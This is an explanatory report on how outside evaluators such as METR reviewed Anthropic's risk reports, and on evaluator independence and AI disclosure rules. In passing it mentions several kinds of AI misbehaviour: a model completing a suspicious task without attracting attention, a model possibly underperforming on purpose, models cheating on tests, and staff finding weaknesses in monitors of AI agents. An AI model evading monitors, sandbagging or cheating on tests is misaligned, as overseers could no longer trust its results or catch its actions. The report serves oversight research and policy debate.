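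Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment Anthropic had published had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention, and the true result was probably lower than reported. The correction helped Anthropic's case by making the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

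METR added in its summary that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it first wrote the report.

### May 2026: a survey of 16 people

The next review concerned automated research, which could speed up dangerous discoveries or outpace safety work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of this kind of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low.

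1. Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so.
2. AI research could serve as an early indicator for other fields, because it was the field Anthropic understood best.
3. The risk from automated research in any field was therefore low for the time being.

Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were saturated, so the company based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR saw the survey questions, the most important of which was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

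The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people initially chose it, and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five again and wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

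METR said it would have been more accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not answer directly. In its original review, METR counted this as a significant issue with the information. It dropped the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it recommended that people read the original.

The missing answer is embarrassing, but even with it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low, as Anthropic needed it to. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have ticked the lowest box. Asking more people would not have helped, because 1,600 employees who all put the chance at 40% would have given a unanimous and apparently reassuring result. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write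 any percentage.

Anthropic followed up only with the participants who gave worrying answers, which could also have biased the result. Suppose one in five participants had misunderstood the question, whichever way they answered. Anthropic would have corrected about one misunderstanding among the five people it contacted and left about two uncorrected among the other eleven. METR called this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

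The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a higher tier of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and its introduction said the company would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached that tier. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated these problems minor and recommended more neutral wording.

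METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's usefulness in the same way, the survey would have made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust the survey, but not to think it erred in the company's favour.

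The step from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk" had a separate weakness. METR pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI progress by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction. Suppose, for example, that choosing the direction takes 10% of a project's time and everything else takes 90%. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 19% of the original time, which is about five times as fast. People would still be indispensable for choosing the direction, so a survey about replacing researchers might not detect the speedup at all.

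On the second step, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. But METR wanted an explicit argument, ideally with comparisons between fields, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate biology or hacking.

### How a true conclusion can be badly supported

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk was very low. But it was uncertain whether the first point was enough to establish that the risk was low. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence to rely on.

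METR got most of its confidence from sources other than Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and information about how staff used it. This material helped, but METR said it still needed the outside evidence before it could call the risk very low.

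A risk report's conclusion can be correct even when its evidence doesn't support it. A surveyor who checks only the front door and declares the house sound may well be right, since most houses are sound, but would have written the same report about a house with a rotten roof.

The 16-person survey has the same weakness over the range that matters. If Opus 4.6 had a 30% chance of replacing a junior researcher and every participant knew it, all 16 would have ticked the lowest box, just as they would if the chance were 1%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result should not move a reader from 30% towards 1%. The result is useful evidence against an 80% chance, but Anthropic's claim was much stronger than that.

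The quality of the argument matters even though the conclusion about Opus 4.6 was right, because a company has to decide on a release before the public has used the model for months. It would matter little if the only question were whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But by the time METR finished its review, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the claim nor the review applied. A similar survey about that model could have been just as reassuring whether or not the model was dangerous.

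In Anthropic's defence, it had little better evidence available once its tests were saturated, and its account of the survey warned that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous". It also gave METR the information that exposed the missing answer. METR found the public summaries of the survey and of the company's monitoring generally consistent with the private information it saw. It recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms used computing power and how much it spent on research.

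### November 2026: low risk, but possibly past the warning threshold

By August 2026 Anthropic could no longer rely on the argument that its models were of little use to researchers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", though rud.is thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

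The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough for two years of progress to happen in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

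METR examined this claim with much more information than it had for the earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive unpublished data, which it was using for a separate assessment of the company's research speed.

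In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible because a warning threshold should be set well short of the danger, while there is still time to act, just as a car's fuel light comes on while there is still petrol in the tank. Doubling the speed of research does not itself cause a catastrophe, and the July models could have doubled it while still being too limited to do great harm. Crossing the threshold would mean that more capable models were likely to arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

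The disagreement about the threshold was also narrower than it sounds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

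METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. If that estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, the true figure would have nearly an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but it did not consider crossing the threshold implausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

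The public sentence was defensible as the company's best estimate. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when the private text put the company almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic also had an interest in that reading, because crossing the threshold would oblige it to show that its new precautions were ready. Before METR's review appeared, Thezvi had made a related complaint about the August report, that Anthropic conceded some of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

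Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. According to thezvi, she wrote after reading her colleagues' assessment of research speed and Anthropic's policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. However, she was judging the situation in November, and the review covered the situation in July.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". In the statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he did not say whether the July models had crossed the threshold. He promised a report in the following weeks on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood relative to its policy, along with new safety and security steps.

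Outsiders still cannot settle the matter after this reply, because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence about research speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid AI progress who complained that METR's assessment of that speed "is missing too much". Cotra disagrees with the sceptic about where AI is heading, but agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence, and both want it from Anthropic.

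### Reports by other developers

No other developer has a comparable run of published reviews, but outsiders have examined some of their evidence. In the 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, assessed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their tests. His main complaint was that the companies did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe.

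One of Stein-Perlman's examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not explain how it had decided that o3 could not yet do so. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, but did not compare them with human scores or say what result would have worried it. Stein-Perlman made a similar criticism of Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.

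He worked from public documents, so he could show that the companies had not made their case publicly, but he couldn't show that they had no case. DeepMind may have had good reasons that it didn't publish. His finding is weaker than METR's in May, when the reviewers had seen unpublished evidence and still thought the published case fell short.

A reporting standard called STREAM would address many of these omissions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. A developer that followed it would explain how each test relates to a real threat, how its staff wrote and scored the questions, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how they interpreted the results. The developer would also report human scores for comparison.

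Like PRISMA, the medical checklist, STREAM covers only what people report, but it would make mistakes easier for readers to find. It was not designed for staff surveys, though the same openness would have helped with Anthropic's. If the company had said in advance how many contrary answers would change its conclusion, readers could have compared that number with the five it received.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models. Its researchers had first trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. They concluded that this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold. METR and other outsiders commented on the method at OpenAI's request before the release, and OpenAI published lists of the recommendations it adopted and those it declined.

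METR gave input on how to run the experiment, which does not mean it agreed that the models were safe. Getting the method right before release matters more for a downloadable model like gpt-oss, because OpenAI could not have recalled it from people who had already downloaded it. With Opus 4.6, by contrast, months of uneventful public use made METR more confident about the model, and Anthropic could have withdrawn it if things had gone badly.

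METR has also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 directly. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist like the one Anthropic later received, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution about relying on such answers, because its first answer on training was wrong and the mistake emerged only when METR asked for details.

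Google and Meta have had less of this scrutiny. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an early 2026 pilot in which METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. xAI is not listed as a participant.

Anthropic has far more faults on record than these companies, but it has also shown reviewers more of its reasoning. Ranking developers by known faults can therefore put a more open developer below an equally flawed one that discloses less. METR learned about the missing survey answer because Anthropic told it. If another company's survey had the same gap and only its own staff had seen the responses, readers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

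## How independent are the outside reviewers whom developers admit?

Most of what outsiders know about the faults in Anthropic's risk reports comes from reviewers Anthropic admitted. The company invited METR, decided what its staff could see and, by November 2026, decided which parts of METR's report the public could read. METR still published criticism that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic. But readers who rely on METR's findings need to know how much power Anthropic had over METR.

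### How a developer can influence a reviewer

The most obvious way for a developer to influence a reviewer is to pay it. METR avoids this by relying on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it doesn't need developers' fees. But a developer can influence a reviewer in other ways, and a reviewer may also depend on people with a stake in the developer.

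| Source of influence | How it could affect a review | METR's work at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A reviewer who needs the fee may soften criticism | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Choice of reviewer | The developer can invite someone it expects to be sympathetic | Anthropic invited METR |
| Access | A reviewer can't weigh evidence it never sees | Very broad, but interviews left out the most sensitive topics |
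| Redaction | Readers lose the evidence behind a conclusion | Anthropic could cut any non-public information |
| Veto | Readers may never learn that a critical review exists | METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk |
| Future access | A reviewer may hold back in order to be invited again | METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports several times and may want to do so again |
| Jobs | A reviewer may hope to work for the developer | One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic |
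| Shared donors | Someone who owns part of the developer may also fund the reviewer | A critic says this is common among evaluators |

Outsiders can usually find a payment in a funding statement, but it is harder for them to detect when a reviewer holds back in the hope of another invitation, which may happen without anyone making a threat. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. If several of these companies stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of the private evidence that makes its reviews valuable.

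There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May 2026 METR called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in August Anthropic gave METR far more data on the same subject. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. Nobody knows how the company would treat a reviewer who concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

### How METR's terms changed

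METR's judgement in its first review, in October 2025, depended partly on Anthropic's answers to a checklist. The main restriction was that METR could not publish those answers. For the March 2026 review, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of Anthropic's report with five passages missing from the public version.

Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on in the report METR reviewed in May. But Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence it had left out of the report, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A developer can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting anything, and readers who judge openness by the number of redactions will miss the omission.

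METR described the process for the May review in an appendix. It did not state in the executive summary, which more people will have read, whether Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Readers need to know this because a veto changes what they can infer from favourable reviews. Four published favourable reviews might be the only four reviews anyone wrote, or the four that a developer allowed out of ten.

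In November, METR stated the redaction terms at the top of both documents it published about Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. This is better for readers than an undisclosed veto, because they can at least learn that something is missing and whether it matters.

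Redactions sometimes matter very little. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked about redactions. Sato, answering for METR, said the redacted material included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. None of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

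METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, internal surveys, counts of the code its staff and models had written, and figures for staff numbers, computing power and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, with a scope fixed in advance. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, according to METR's account, which thezvi quotes at length.

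METR also depended on two Anthropic employees who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up research there. An outside team could hardly have done the work in eleven weeks without such people, but their involvement means that employees of the company under review helped prepare the evidence.

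The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the past year's progress.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included new models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. Outsiders could not have calculated the higher figure without being admitted. The two figures are consistent,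 since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

The estimate depends considerably on which models and methods the analyst chooses.

| Estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
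| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports the second-to-last estimate, 1.4, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. This estimate is awkward for METR. If progress across all developers sped up by a factor of only 1.4, Anthropic might have been unusually slow before October 2025, or its index might have understated its earlier models. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. How worrying the acceleration is depends on which explanation is right, and readers have few ways to tell.

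METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and did not yet make the most important contributions alone.

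In informal Slack polls at the company, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because making individuals more productive doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish an experiment.

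METR gave reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months. The team disagreed, but most members settled on a figure of about two, according to the German text on uncutnews.ch.

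The reviewers found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months. But they weren't confident, because their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail. A team with half the time might have reported one of those earlier views in good faith.

Anthropic does not appear to have dictated METR's conclusions. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so the evidence changed their minds. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they also concluded that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Still, it is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because it was about to sell shares to the public,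 and news that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

### What the redactions cost the reader

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR discloses this at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The cuts included analysis of what might slow progress down. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

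Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". One of its co-founders made the same argument in a public statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right decision and said it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

This argument is reasonable, since METR's main worry is that progress could become dangerously fast. But redactions that keep a dangerous method from spreading also keep a valuable one from competitors shortly before a share sale. Readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served, and Anthropic has an incentive to redact for either reason.

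The redactions prevent readers from judging how well the evidence supports METR's verdict. They could not reverse the verdict, because METR reached it from the full evidence and was free to publish it. METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine them. A second team of experts might therefore well settle on a different figure. With only the public evidence, a reader can get anything from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing the method, and can narrow that range only by trusting METR's judgement.

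thezvi thinks METR was hinting at a stronger argument than the one it could publish. That may be so, since METR says some of its most important findings are among the redactions. But a sceptic could suspect that the hidden evidence was weaker or more ambiguous than the public benchmark figures, and neither can check.

### The evaluators' own standard

METR and other evaluators have a written standard for independence, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Evaluators who follow it complete a checklist for readers. Among other conditions, AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct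 competitor.

The most detailed criticism comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, whose *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the industry to count as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of one member organisation's chief executive, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then run the AI programme of a charity that funds such work.

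Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks an outsider would, and asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because the public has to trust the arrangement and not just the individuals.

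Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. An investor in Shell who funds inspectors probably wants them to find little pollution. A donor who owns shares in an AI company but funds research on catastrophic risk may want the company to prosper, fear its products, or quite possibly both. Such a donor could push an evaluator towards alarm. Bak-Coleman has his own leaning, since he calls it a "crank" claim that AI is about to destroy humanity. His diagram shows the connections, but he doesn't identify an evaluation that any donor changed.

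After the November post, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes how he went through it in December, looking for conflicts of interest that its checklist would miss. He complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on such conflicts, while medical journal editors manage with about one page.

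His best objection concerns the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no" to the question about employment. He found cases of each kind:

- One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job during the assessment.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI joined METR, which credited him in a report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent job.
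- Another researcher had advised OpenAI on the risk of persuasion by AI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, another evaluator.

Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the job talks, so METR was open about the conflict even though the checklist didn't require it. That is to METR's credit, but a standard shouldn't depend on evaluators volunteering more than it requires. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The Forum could fix this gap by adding a time period to the question, along with job offers and negotiations.

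An evaluator can refuse all payment from developers, but its staff may still hope for a salaried job with one. Evidence from medicine suggests that this gap in independence is serious. Among reviews of artificial sweeteners, authors' personal ties affected the conclusions more than the declared sponsor did.

Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, assesses the company with money from their father's charity, and then accepts a well-paid job there. He thinks none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this. He also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't deal with evaluators' hopes of future access. The last problem is real, but no disclosure form could solve it, because every evaluator who needs private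 data has the same hope.

### Embedded assessors and public panels

The Forum's standard will matter more if evaluators start to work inside developers for long periods, much as regulators' resident inspectors do in American nuclear plants. In an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work, the Forum asked developers to use ones that are "meaningfully independent". Anthropic has made its own commitment to embedded evaluators, but METR's eleven-week assessment began earlier and was separate from it.

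Assessors on shorter placements have found weaknesses that an outsider reading documents would miss. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found more weaknesses. A developer has good reason to want these results, since it can repair the weaknesses, but less reason to want an embedded assessor's opinion that a launch should wait.

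In November 2026 OpenAI announced the first phase of its own embedded assessments. One of the assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement, because the rule against financial control covers only the developer under evaluation.

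The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor often has little. Still, the case shows that an assessor can have an interest in finding fault. The reviews of diet drinks that the sugar industry funded all reached unfavourable conclusions, so a competitor's money deserves the same attention as the developer's. Under the rules American heart specialists follow when writing treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

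Publicly commissioned reviews need the same scrutiny. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported for the British news site Byline Times that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A tie to a company's donor is more remote than a job at the company, and acknowledging a conflict isn't admitting that it changed any finding. But it would be unfair for Anthropic's critics to count such a tie against METR and ignore it in a UN panel.

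Governments also have their own interests. A country that hopes to attract AI companies may prefer a panel that reassures, while a country that has fallen behind may want one that alarms. Readers can ask the same questions about any public panel as about METR: who chose the members, who pays them, what they could see, who could edit the text, and where they worked before and hope to work next.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

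Much of this argument depends on guesses about what reviewers would do under other rules, but economists have tested such a change in a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

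The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed several rules together:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory.
3. Other technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
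4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeated measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where a false reading would please the client without attracting attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

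The experiment is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of medical reviews, because the factories that faced the new rules were chosen at random. But the researchers introduced the rules as a package, so we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed. If most of the improvement came from repeating the measurements, paying AI evaluators from a pool would achieve little without that step.

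AI evaluation also differs from measuring smoke, where a second technician can repeat a reading with the same instrument and expect nearly the same number. METR and Anthropic's own researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence on research speed, so a different answer from a second team wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had cheated. The Gujarat auditors were also making up numbers, and nobody has accused METR of anything like that.

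### Comparing the remedies

Under pooled funding, developers, governments or both would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. This would do most for the independence of commercial testing firms that depend on developers' fees. METR already refuses those fees, so it would gain less, though a large enough fund could free it from relying on donors with stakes in AI. The fund would need managers whom the developers don't appoint, because otherwise the managers would depend on developers as the evaluators do now.

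Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing their own reviewers. It would also remove most of the pressure on evaluators to please a developer in order to keep their access, because a lottery would decide who gets the next job. But few organisations can do this work, and fewer can protect a developer's secrets. If there were five qualified evaluators and two had ties to a competitor, only three would be left to draw from. Developers could still start by drawing from a short list that they and the evaluators had agreed on.

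A second team could redo part of an assessment with the same private data, as the repeated measurements did in Gujarat. At Anthropic, such a team could have estimated the acceleration from the internal test scores without knowing METR's answer. If it had also got about 1.9, readers would have had a reason besides METR's reputation to trust the figure. This would probably take a developer little extra work, since it would already have collected the data.

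A cooling-off period would bar evaluators from joining a developer for some time after assessing it, and from assessing a former employer too soon after leaving it. It would have covered the job talks at Anthropic, which were only disclosed. But good evaluators are scarce and developers pay well, so a long ban might drive people out of evaluation. A one-year ban for evaluators who write the conclusions, and disclosure for the rest, seems a fair compromise. An evaluator who starts job talks during an assessment could hand the work to a colleague.

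Another remedy is to keep the conflicted authors and warn the people who check their work about the conflict. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems against theft and attack. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and two of the three own shares in it. The paper states that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services.

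RAND, where several of the other authors work, gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure of conflicts of interest before they read the paper. It asked them whether the methods could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had no financial interest in the outcome. Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that such warnings make reviewers examine methods and conclusions more closely.

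Irregular had a real conflict of interest in that paper because it sells both security testing and audits of AI companies. Specifications for first-rate security testing ranked second among the most cost-effective priorities, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh among the most important. Outside experts chose the rankings, which is some protection, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues give readers enough information to see where bias could have entered, but they don't say what the peer reviewers objected to or what changed as a result. Publishing the reviewers' comments would make this remedy considerably more convincing.

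METR could adopt the same practice now by sending its draft assessments, with a list of every staff member's ties, to peer reviewers outside the industry. But those reviewers could see private evidence only if the developer admitted them too. Every remedy here depends on the developer's permission in this way, except one that gives somebody a legal right to see the evidence. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the complete version of METR's November report. Legislators could then have their own experts read it in confidence, which would address Anthropic's objection about helping competitors as long as nobody leaked it.

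## What must developers publish, and who must check it?

Two sets of rules on developers' risk documents are in force in December 2026, the European Union's for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also impose the first American requirement to hire an outside auditor, starting on 1 January 2028.

| Rule, and status in December 2026 | What the developer must write | Who sees it | Must an outsider check? | What happens if it misleads |
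|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (an optional way to meet binding rules) | A report on each model, justifying why its risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office, almost always unredacted; the public gets a summary at most | Yes, outsiders must test the model, with two exceptions | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
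| California SB 53 (in force) | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The public, with redactions; only the state sees summaries about internal use | No | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
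| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Yes, every year from 2028, for compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | No reported requirement | Not applicable | Signatories promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

### The European code of practice

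The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can meet these duties by following the code of practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

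A company that follows the code's safety chapter gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, a Model Report by the time it launches a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. METR had asked for something similar in its review of Anthropic's pilot report. The company must also supply every test result relevant to understanding the risks, with human scores for comparison where applicable. For each relevant test, it attaches at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't select only favorable ones.

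The public may see very little of this. Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

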